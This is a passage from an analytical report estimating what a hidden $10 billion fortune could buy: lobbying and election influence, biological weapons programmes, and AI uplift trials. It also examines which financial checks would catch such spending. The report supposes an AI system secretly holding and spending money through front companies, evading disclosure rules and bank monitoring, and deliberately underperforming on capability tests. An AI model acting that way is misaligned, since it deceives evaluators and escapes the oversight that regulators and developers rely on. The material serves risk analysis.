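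Meta spends less on lobbying in Brussels than in Washington. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.9 million in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company and a rate of about $24 million a year. Meta declared lobbying costs of about €10 million a year in the European Union's transparency register, where organisations report their own spending, when the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl examined it in October 2025. The groups put the whole digital industry's declared spending at €151 million.

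These totals understate the cost of influencing a government, because the American filings leave out most advertising aimed at the public, grants to research institutes, and lobbying of state governments.

### The price of an election

Political advertisers spent more than $12 billion on the November 2026 midterm elections, according to figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact reported in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026). That was 8% more than in the 2024 presidential cycle and about three times as much as in the 2018 midterms. The total covers contests at every level, including nearly $3.4 billion for Senate races, $2.4 billion for the House and $2.6 billion for governors. Advertisers spent $1.86 billion of it in 2025 and a little over $10 billion in 2026, and the 2026 spending equals about 3.4% of the noise floor.

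Advertising is only part of a campaign's budget. USAFacts' *How much are candidates spending for the 2026 midterm?* (2026) reports that congressional candidates had spent around $3.2 billion by late October. Outside groups, which campaign independently of the candidates, reported another $3.69 billion, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). The total is $6.9 billion, so a $10 billion fortune could have outspent them all combined. A full count of state and federal races would be higher. Washington Examiner's *Midterm Countdown* (2026) cites OpenSecrets figures showing that the 2022 midterms cost more than $16.7 billion.

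A few very rich people already spend on this scale. Semblen found that the 25 largest individual donors gave outside groups at least $1.03 billion, an average of about $41 million each. Corporations' federal political spending reached a record $646 million, according to Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections*. A funder with $500 million a year would be among the biggest of many large spenders in American politics.

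Election spending often goes to the losing side. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) matched $3.2 billion of outside spending in the general election with the results and found that 44% of it had supported the winner. One group, Texas PAC, spent $181.9 million on a single race and lost. WinSenate, which supports Democrats, spent all of its $281.5 million on the winning side, while SLF PAC, which supports Republicans, spent only 3% of its $345.1 million that way. That gap reflects a good year for Democrats far more than any difference in skill.

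The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69%. But donors like to back likely winners, so the richer side would win most races even if money had no effect. In 1994, Steven Levitt tried to remove this bias by comparing elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so that their personal qualities stayed roughly constant. He found that an extra $100,000 moved the vote by less than a third of a percentage point. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They did find effects in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where voters cannot simply follow their party.

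### AI companies' election money

In 2026, people and companies with a stake in AI regulation spent heavily on both sides through super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums for independent campaigning but cannot give money to candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

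Leading the Future, the larger network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm but barred it from spending the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

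Their biggest fight was over a Democratic primary for Congress in June, in which Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-sponsored the state's AI safety law, was a candidate. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million, and a report carried by the radio station WYSU (2026) counts more than $29 million when other technology groups are included. Bores came second, although Public First had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is unclear what Leading the Future gained.

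The networks were more cautious after that. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge, who attributes the retreat to public anger about data centres and jobs. Leading the Future still spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent coined the name "Data Center Darline" and won. Opponents can evidently use money from an unpopular source against the candidate it supports.

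Many of the advertisements avoided the subject of AI. Koltai found one arm of Leading the Future praising a Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's movement while another arm praised a Republican as a warrior for it. If such an advertisement helps a candidate win, the new member may feel somewhat grateful to the funder, but the voters have not endorsed the funder's policy.

### Advertisements made with AI

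Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, according to a count by the journalism institute Poynter (reported in Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That is more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, mainly because spending in 2024 was no more than about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups ran about 90% of the midterm advertisements.

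The true total is probably higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes one such count. The researchers followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and looked for artificial images in the advertisements they already tracked. By early September they had found 164 advertisements, with just under $80 million spent on them, and they called this an undercount. These methods could easily miss a convincing advertisement without a disclaimer, and more than 70% of AI campaign videos had none, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the missing disclaimers to a patchwork of state laws.

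The $187 million is the cost of showing the advertisements, not of making them. AI can make videos very cheap to produce, but a campaign still has to pay for airtime, and a persuasive chatbot still needs people to talk to. People chose and paid for these advertisements, so the spending is evidence about AI as a tool for campaigners, not about AI systems as funders.

| What the money paid for | Amount | Share of the $10 billion fortune |
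|---|---|---|
| All political advertising, 2025–26 | more than $12 billion | more than 120% |
| Registered federal lobbying, 2025 | $5.3 billion | 53% |
| Outside spending on congressional races, 2025–26 | $3.69 billion | 37% |
| Promotion of AI-made advertisements, 2025–26 | $187 million | 1.9% |
| AI super PACs' spending on congressional races, 2025–26 | $79 million | 0.8% |
| Lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia since the start of 2024 | $37 million | 0.4% |

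The rows overlap, because outside groups spend much of their money on advertising, so they should not be added together.

### Why is there so little money in politics?

The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, and its laws affect the value of nearly every US company. Registered lobbying costs less than 0.1% of that budget. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1972 that political favours seemed strangely cheap compared with their value to the recipients.

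Tullock's later model of political contests shows how strange this is. Suppose two rivals spend *x* and *y* competing for a favour worth *V*, and the first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). Its expected profit is *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*, so it should keep spending until the last dollar adds only one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. If the rivals are identical, *x* equals *y* and each spends *V*/4, so together they spend half the value of the favour. A favour worth $1 billion should therefore attract $500 million of lobbying, but few causes attract nearly that much.

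*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reports that defence companies and people associated with them gave about $13 million to candidates and parties in the 2000 election cycle, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. That is about $10,000 of contracts for every dollar given. If donations really bought contracts at that rate, the companies should have given much more.

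Their answer is that most donors are not buying policy. Individuals supply most campaign money, and they give more as their incomes rise, much as they would to a charity or a football club. The three researchers also reviewed the studies of whether donations change legislators' votes. Only about one in four found evidence that they do, and in the researchers' own analysis the relationship largely disappeared once they allowed for legislators' existing views and their voters' interests.

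Spending could also be low for other reasons, some of them less reassuring. Companies that would all gain from a law may each wait for somebody else to pay. A politician can't sell an outcome that depends on hundreds of colleagues, and no court would enforce the sale. Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, argue that an interest group can influence politicians by threatening to fund their opponents. If a politician gives way, the group doesn't have to spend the money, so spending could be small even where influence is large.

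The last explanation fits the AI super PACs. Sledge describes their model, copied from the cryptocurrency industry, as building up a large fund to punish candidates who favour regulation. A $10 billion fund could frighten far more politicians than a $125 million one. But a threat works only if its targets know about it, so whoever controlled a hidden fortune would have to give up some secrecy, though perhaps not their anonymity.

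### How well has lobbying paid?

The best-known estimate of a very high return comes from *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), by Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz. They studied a 2004 law that temporarily cut the tax on profits American companies brought home from abroad, from 35% to 5.25%. The companies that lobbied for it saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying, a return of about 22,000%.

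That figure is the tax saved divided by the cost of the campaign, so it doesn't measure the effect of the lobbying. If lobbying raised the chance that Congress would pass the law by 10 percentage points, the expected return was about $22 per dollar, and at half a point it was only $1.10. More than 800 companies used the tax holiday, including many that had not lobbied for it. The saving is also overstated, because companies owed most of this tax only when they brought the profits home, and many would have left the money abroad without the holiday. Finally, the researchers chose a campaign that had succeeded, which makes lobbying look more profitable than it would if failed campaigns were counted.

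Karam Kang's 2016 paper avoided some of these problems by studying all federal energy bills in one two-year Congress, whether they passed or not. It found that lobbying had a very small effect on a bill's chance of becoming law, but the average return was still more than 130% because the stakes were so high. This seems a better guide than the tax holiday, and it partly reconciles the two sides of the argument, because lobbying can be profitable for a company even when it rarely changes the outcome. For someone worried about AI safety, lobbying's small effect on outcomes matters more than its profit.

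Results also depend on whom the lobbyist can reach. De Figueiredo and Brian Silverman found in 2006 that universities gained $11 to $36 in earmarked federal grants for each dollar of lobbying if their senator or representative sat on the committee that allocated the money. Other universities gained almost nothing. Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, according to a 2012 study by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, so their clients were probably paying partly for the connection.

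Donations can create such connections. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. It told some offices that the attendees were donors and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the office expected donors. The experiment didn't measure whether the meetings changed any votes.

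Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff (2006) explain this as a subsidy, in which lobbyists supply research, draft text and political advice so that an ally can do more for a shared cause. On this view, funders have little to offer hostile legislators. The AI networks' preference for safe seats is consistent with this, since the likely winner will be in Congress with or without their money and may later take their calls.

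Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that policy usually stayed the same and that money had little connection to success. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress. Most bills fail without anyone paying to stop them, so an opponent of regulation could spend heavily and take credit for failures that would have happened anyway.

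### Why the returns cannot be scaled up

The average return of $220 per dollar is a poor guide to what new spending would achieve, because it is calculated from money already spent, often on the easiest opportunities. A new funder needs to know the return on the next dollar. Applying the average to $10 billion would give an implausible $2.2 trillion of benefits.

Tullock's formula shows how much lobbying spending can differ from the value of the favour it seeks. Suppose a favour is worth $1 billion and opponents spend a fixed $10 million to prevent it.

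| Total spending | Chance of winning | Average return per dollar | Return per dollar added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | $50 | $50 |
| $20 million | 67% | $33 | $17 |
| $90 million | 90% | $10 | $3.30 |
| $1 billion | 99% | $0.99 | $0.10 |

The prize is never worth more than $1 billion, and each dollar spent beyond $90 million brings in less than a dollar. The rate of return in the first row therefore doesn't hold for larger sums, because at that rate $1 billion of spending would bring in $50 billion. The table also overstates the gains from heavy spending, because real opponents would respond by raising more money.

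Physical limits also matter. Ten billion dollars is $18.7 million for each of the 535 members of Congress, but money can't give members more hours for meetings. A campaign that tried to buy another $10 billion of advertising in an election year would roughly double the demand for airtime, drive up its price and annoy viewers. One worry consistent with the formula is that a funder with no interest in profit might pay $1 billion to raise its chance of stopping a particular safety law from 90% to 99%.

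### What limits a funder that is not human?

Since an AI system is not a legal person, a human or a company has to hire the lobbyist or make the donation, and appear in the records. For each client, lobbying firms must file a quarterly report listing the lobbyists, the issues, the agencies or houses of Congress they approached and the fee, as the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* explains. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Federal law also forbids political donations in another person's name. Corporations may not give directly to federal candidates, but they may fund super PACs.

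Foreign citizens without permanent residence, foreign companies and foreign governments may not spend money on American elections. They may lobby, but many of those who act for them must register and disclose the relationship. The election ban also prevents those foreign citizens from taking part in an American company's decisions about election spending. No equivalent rule appears to cover an AI system that makes those decisions, presumably because nobody considered that case when the law was written.

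Disclosure also has a large gap because some nonprofits, including the "social welfare" groups known as 501(c)(4)s, do not have to name their donors publicly. Public First's nonprofit arm is one of them. Koltai could trace its payments to super PACs but could not identify all of its funders from its own filings. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, estimated that money from undisclosed sources in the 2024 federal elections reached a record $1.9 billion, almost a fifth of the $10 billion fortune.

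Even complete disclosure would identify only the legal donor, who may not control the money. Prosecutors said Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, used more than $100 million of customers' money for political donations before the 2022 midterms, some of it in colleagues' names. The donations were public at the time, but the source of the money became known only after FTX collapsed. The donations brought Bankman-Fried a good deal of attention in Washington, but Congress never passed the cryptocurrency bill he supported.

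## What do past programmes show about the cost of biological weapons?

Biological weapons have no market price. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile them, so historians have estimated their cost from official inquiries and defectors' accounts. The Soviet Union employed a workforce the size of a small city, while Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult, failed with a fraction of that. The $10 billion fortune in the example is large compared with the budgets of most of these programmes, but those budgets are a poor guide to which programmes succeeded.

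### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The best-known staff figures come from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation at the centre of the programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports his count of about 70,000 scientists and technicians in all. Biopreparat employed about 40,000 people, of whom about 9,000 were scientists and engineers. The defence ministry's institutes employed roughly 15,000 more, and the agriculture ministry about 10,000.

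These numbers are more reliable than any estimate in dollars, because the budget was secret and Soviet planners, not markets, set prices and wages. At the $50,000 salary used earlier, 70,000 people would cost roughly $3.5 billion a year, not counting buildings and equipment. The $10 billion fortune would cover their salaries for less than three years. Even a payroll on this scale would be only about 1.2% of the $300 billion noise floor, so it would not be noticeable in the gap between GDP and GDI.

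The Soviet programme also didn't stand out much to Western intelligence agencies, even though they were looking for it. In 1979 a leak from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the first defector from Biopreparat, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed after reaching Britain in 1989 that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the standard history of the programme draws far more on interviews with former Soviet scientists than on declassified records.

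Biopreparat also provides another estimate of how well large groups keep secrets. It was about 15 years old when Pasechnik defected. If 40,000 people had a 50% chance of keeping its true size secret that long, then by Grimes's method each had about a one-in-a-million chance of exposing it in any year, a quarter of the PRISM figure. But many of the 40,000 must have known little, and the Soviet state had closed borders and a secret police, so a private employer could not expect the same secrecy.

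### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the most useful case for judging what private money can do. A US Senate inquiry that year estimated the cult's wealth at around $1 billion, a tenth of the fortune in the example. Its weapons work cost much less than that. The cult also had members with scientific training, a leader who wanted mass casualties, and several years in which the police largely left it alone.

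The subway attack killed more than a dozen people, but the cult's biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) notes that the biological programme failed despite impressive resources and dedicated personnel. A detailed study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, also judged it a failure but found the chemical programme more capable than the subway attack suggested, according to Lawfare's summary. Since the same organisation ran both programmes, a lack of money or motive cannot easily explain the difference. Danzig attributed part of it to practical experience, saying that biological work requires "a hands-on feel" that nobody gets from following instructions (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)).

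One cult is weak evidence for a general rule. NTI, a security organisation in Washington, points out that analysts have very few cases, and that most writers on Aum have focused on its chemical attacks or its strange beliefs. Danzig's team interviewed key members, some on death row, but people recalling their failures years later may misjudge the causes. Groups that gave up early would also have left little to study.

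Lawfare's commentator drew a less comfortable lesson from the report, that such groups fail repeatedly but keep trying. Money can pay for more attempts, and if each had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. But Aum's attempts were hardly independent, because the same people made them with the same gaps in their knowledge, and another year's budget would not necessarily have closed those gaps.

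### A project that cost $1.9 million

People in policy debates cite small research projects as evidence that biology has become cheap. In the summer of 2025, for example, the research group Active Site ran an eight-week trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. That is 0.02% of the $10 billion fortune, whose $500 million annual return could fund about 260 such trials a year.

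The total shows that a well-equipped project in modern biology can cost thousands of times less than a state programme. But it covers a supervised study with ethics approval, so it is not the price of a weapon, or even a lower limit on that price. METR says the main obstacle to running more trials like this one is finding talented people, especially people who can organise them. This trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. If researchers with lawful suppliers and no need for secrecy find it harder to get staff than money, someone buying in secret probably would too.

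### Why money has predicted success so poorly

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has made the fullest argument that money and information are not enough to build biological weapons. Her paper *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) examined past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that gathering information and expertise did not guarantee success. Results also depended on how managers organised the work and whether the scientists learned from each other. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) describes weapons development as slow and expensive, with results that rarely met expectations however much a government invested.

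Much of the argument depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice or by working beside someone who already has it. A cook can follow a recipe exactly and still ruin the dish because they don't know how the dough should feel. An employer can buy the recipe and hire someone who has made the dish before, but that person may be less useful in a different kitchen with different colleagues.

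If this is right, secrecy hampers a weapons programme in ways that don't appear in its budget. Keeping workers from understanding a project stops them from exposing it, but also from correcting each other's mistakes. Lawfare's commentator thought that Aum's secrecy and hierarchy sometimes kept it from using what it already had. The contact through which workers share skills also spreads secrets. Even in the Soviet programme, Biopreparat scientists learned about some of the secret plans from military colleagues, while working together or in relaxed conversation.

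If only an AI system knew the plan, it might avoid part of this dilemma by correcting every worker's mistakes itself. The organisational lessons of the Soviet and Japanese programmes would then apply less well to it than to a human conspiracy. But it would still depend on what its workers noticed and reported, and beginners may not know which details matter.

### Are those limits disappearing?

Biology has become much cheaper since the 1990s, as critics of the argument point out. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 two decades later. Lower prices change very little for a buyer with $10 billion, whose main problem was never money, but a fall in the skill required would matter. Lower prices matter more for how many poorer groups could afford to try.

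Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the need for skill is already a weaker barrier than many policymakers assume. They think the simplest kinds of misuse would require only foundational laboratory skills, and they warn against relying on inexperience for security. Their view can be partly reconciled with the history, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied programmes that were trying to build weapons, often ambitious ones, and a less ambitious project may need less skill. But Aum had members with scientific training and still failed, so "foundational" skills cannot be trivial to acquire.

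Automation could remove some of the need for skill. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents plan molecular biology experiments from requests in ordinary language and run the instruments. Its demonstrations did not involve living cells or animals. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, accepts that such laboratories reduce the expertise their users need, but notes that people built this one, kept it supplied and stepped in when equipment failed. The expertise had moved from the user to the people who ran the laboratory. A hidden buyer would therefore need less expertise, but those people could ask what an experiment was for.

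In a podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarised, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that AI and other new tools do not overcome the skill barrier, because they create new problems that take new expertise to solve. That was a reasonable view of the models of January 2024, and researchers have since tested it directly.

### Trials of AI help for novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest laboratory test, the Active Site trial, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. 77 people could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The participants worked on laboratory tasks for eight weeks without human guidance, and assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant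 was in. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people finished in either group that the result doesn't prove AI was useless. It is compatible with AI having cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would probably have detected an improvement only if the success rate with AI had exceeded 20%. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

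An earlier pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees, none with laboratory experience, also found no significant difference, but a study that small was very unlikely to detect one.

AI helps novices much more with work done on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models working alone were often more accurate still. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks from the Active Site trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, which led to some failures that looked like poor laboratory technique. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the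 most serious mistakes.

That is a strong reason not to treat the 2025 result as current. But it doesn't show that a new trial would find a large effect, because better advice may only get novices to the next practical difficulty. SecureBio also took part in this reanalysis, and Mak worked on both the reanalysis and the essay about tacit knowledge, so the two are not independent.

It is harder to say how much an improvement in laboratory performance would raise the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement. One possible explanation for the smaller number is that AI would make only some of the people who pose a risk five times as likely to succeed. If those people account for a share *f*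 of the risk and the rest stays the same, the total risk is multiplied by 1 + 4*f*, which equals 2 when *f* is a quarter. The other three-quarters would come from accidents and from people who already have the skills.

Novices with an AI adviser are a fair model of an AI system that needs people to do its physical work. A system with $10 billion could try to hire trained biologists instead, and the trials provide little evidence of what biologists could do with its help. However, trained biologists would also be the most likely to recognise and report a dangerous project. The system would also face outside checks, such as screening of synthetic DNA orders.

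### What the developers conclude

OpenAI now rates its leading models as dangerous enough in biology to need special safeguards. In November 2026 it rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help people with basic training create a known threat. The next level, "Critical", covers models that could help experts create new and highly dangerous threats, or could complete the whole process without human intervention.

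The rating is more pessimistic than the Active Site result, but the two do not directly conflict, because the trial used models more than a year older and the rating describes what a model could do before safeguards restrict it. The results of Anthropic's tests earlier in 2026 fell between the two. Plans for a hypothetical catastrophe written by biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 when the biologists used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 when they had only the internet. The assessors considered none of the plans fully workable.

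In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively doubts that the new models deserve the "Critical" rating in biology. They scored slightly lower than the previous model on some of the biological tests, and Mowshowitz worries that they may recognise when they are being tested and deliberately do worse. An AI system hiding a fortune would have an obvious reason to do that, so a low score would be weak evidence that it lacked the skill.

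## Which checks work at the scale of these prices?

A single DNA order, bank transfer or company registration is far too small to show in GDP, which only records such dealings in aggregate, but the sellers, banks and registries that process them can examine each one. In principle, their checks are much more sensitive. An American bank must report a suspicious transaction of $5,000, which is one sixty-millionth of the $300 billion noise floor. But a reporting threshold only determines which cases a check covers, and someone still has to recognise the dangerous ones and be able to stop them.

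| Check | Smallest case it covers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| US bank reports of suspicious transactions | $5,000 | In force |
| US company ownership register | A 25% stake, or substantial control | US companies permanently exempt since August 2026; states are suing |
| EU company ownership registers | A 25% stake, or control by other means | In force, but several countries were late in opening access |
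| Analysis of public cryptocurrency ledgers | No minimum | Ledgers are public by design; exchanges must identify customers |
| US customer checks by cloud providers | None set | Proposed in January 2024; no final rule by the end of 2025 |
| US screening of synthetic DNA orders | A minimum length of DNA, whatever the price | Voluntary for most sellers; President Trump ordered new federal rules in May 2025 |

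### Reports from banks

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. They must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, even if they look innocent. The cash threshold hasn't changed since the early 1970s, when $10,000 was worth roughly eight times as much, so inflation has made the rule much stricter. A Senate bill of October 2025, the STREAMLINE Act, would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and the banks' threshold for suspicious transactions to $10,000.

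FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity, about 13,000 a day, and 21.5 million cash reports. Of the prices in earlier sections, a fake account and a $25 errand fall below the $5,000 threshold, while a $42,000 bribe and a $207,000 server rental are well above it. But banks report only payments that look suspicious to them, and a company's payment to a cloud provider looks normal.

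The reports are more useful for investigating known suspects than for finding new ones. In fiscal 2025, Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators found earlier filings on the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases they opened, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a filing. Once investigators have a name, banks can find the accounts quickly. Agencies asked banks about 6,883 people and organisations that year and got 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine per name. The accounts an AI system controlled would not be in its name, so investigators would first need to suspect a front company or its owner.

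Most suspicious activity reports lead to no visible action. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) surveyed 19 of the large American banks that the Bank Policy Institute represents, and found that law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports at the median bank. The institute wants lighter reporting rules, and its figure leaves out investigators who search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. They and other authorised users made 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. Even so, probably nobody reads most of the reports closely.

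Better software would only partly solve this, because dangerous payments are so rare. Suppose one payment in ten million serves a dangerous purpose, and a bank's software flags 99% of the dangerous payments and only 0.1% of the innocent ones. Out of ten million payments, it would flag the single dangerous one and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about 1 in 10,000 flagged payments would be dangerous. Cutting the false alarms tenfold would raise that only to about 1 in 1,000.

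Investigators have a better chance of finding illicit money when they know what kind of activity to look for. Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity* describes an analysis of bank reports on 2024 transactions that identified about $9 billion that might belong to Iranian networks. That is nearly as much as the $10 billion fortune in the example, but only 3% of the noise floor, so no national statistic would have revealed it. FinCEN separately analyzed 67,540 reports of suspected human smuggling from 2023 to 2025, which flagged nearly $5 billion, or roughly $74,000 per report. Bank reports can evidently reveal flows as large as the fortune in the example. But analysts already knew about the sanctions on Iran and the smugglers' routes, and much of the money had moved by the time they added it up.

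All of this assumes that banks monitor their transactions. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind these reports. According to the Justice Department, the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. This was one bank's failure, and regulators eventually found it.

### The plot of 11 September 2001

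The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. The 9/11 Commission estimated in 2004 that the plot had cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000. About $300,000 of this passed through the hijackers' accounts at American banks. The $10 billion fortune could pay for 20,000 such plots at $500,000 each.

Banks had to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, and the September 11 plot cost at least 80 times that. But the 9/11 Commission's staff found that no bank had filed such a report about any of the 19 hijackers before the attacks. The hijackers used their own names and spent the money on things like rent, food and flying lessons. The staff did not blame the banks, because nothing about the transactions would have looked criminal to them. After the attacks, records of the transactions helped the FBI reconstruct how the plotters had paid for everything.

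Congress tightened the rules within weeks, and banks now have to verify the identity of everyone who opens an account. They also report far more. Banks filed about 200,000 reports in 2001, while banks and other businesses together filed 4.8 million in fiscal 2025. These changes probably wouldn't expose a similar plot today, since more reports don't make rent payments look suspicious. According to FinCEN, 15.1% of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations had links to bank or cash reports in fiscal 2025, compared with 38.8% of its active complex financial crime investigations.

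The plot is an extreme case, and people remember it because it succeeded. Attempts that a bank report helped to stop are much less famous, and a fair success rate would have to include them. But the plot shows that the spending needed for mass murder can exceed the reporting threshold and still go unnoticed.

### Who owns the company?

Since a front company's payments can look normal, an investigator may do better to find out who is behind the company. Registers of beneficial owners, the people who really own or control a company, are meant to provide that information. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small American companies to report anyone with substantial control or a stake of at least 25%. FinCEN expected more than 32 million companies to report.

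In March 2025, FinCEN exempted American companies and owners from the rule requiring companies to report who owns them. This removed over 99% of the companies that had been subject to the rule, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. The exemption became permanent on 11 August 2026. FinCEN will also delete what American owners had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

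The Treasury argues that the rule burdened millions of law-abiding businesses and that ending it does not compromise national security. But the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for corporate transparency, quotes the head of the National District Attorneys Association as saying that the exemption has "significantly hindered" investigations of shell companies. GAO recommended that the Treasury find ways to address the gap, but the Treasury rejected the recommendation. Most states collect the names of a company's officers or managers, but GAO notes that these people may not be the owners.

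The courts could still reverse the change. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to restore the reporting requirement and stop the deletion. It was unclear whether the deletion had already begun. In June, more than two dozen Republican attorneys general from other states asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to the constitutionality of the law itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026).

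Losing the register may have hurt investigators less than these numbers suggest, because few of them were ever able to use it much. Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information* describes another GAO report, which found that the Treasury had limited other federal agencies' access to the data. Banks also still have to identify the owners of companies that open accounts, though FinCEN relaxed that rule too in February 2026. A bank now generally has to ask only when a company opens its first account, unless it later learns something that casts doubt on the answer or its own risk procedures require another check.

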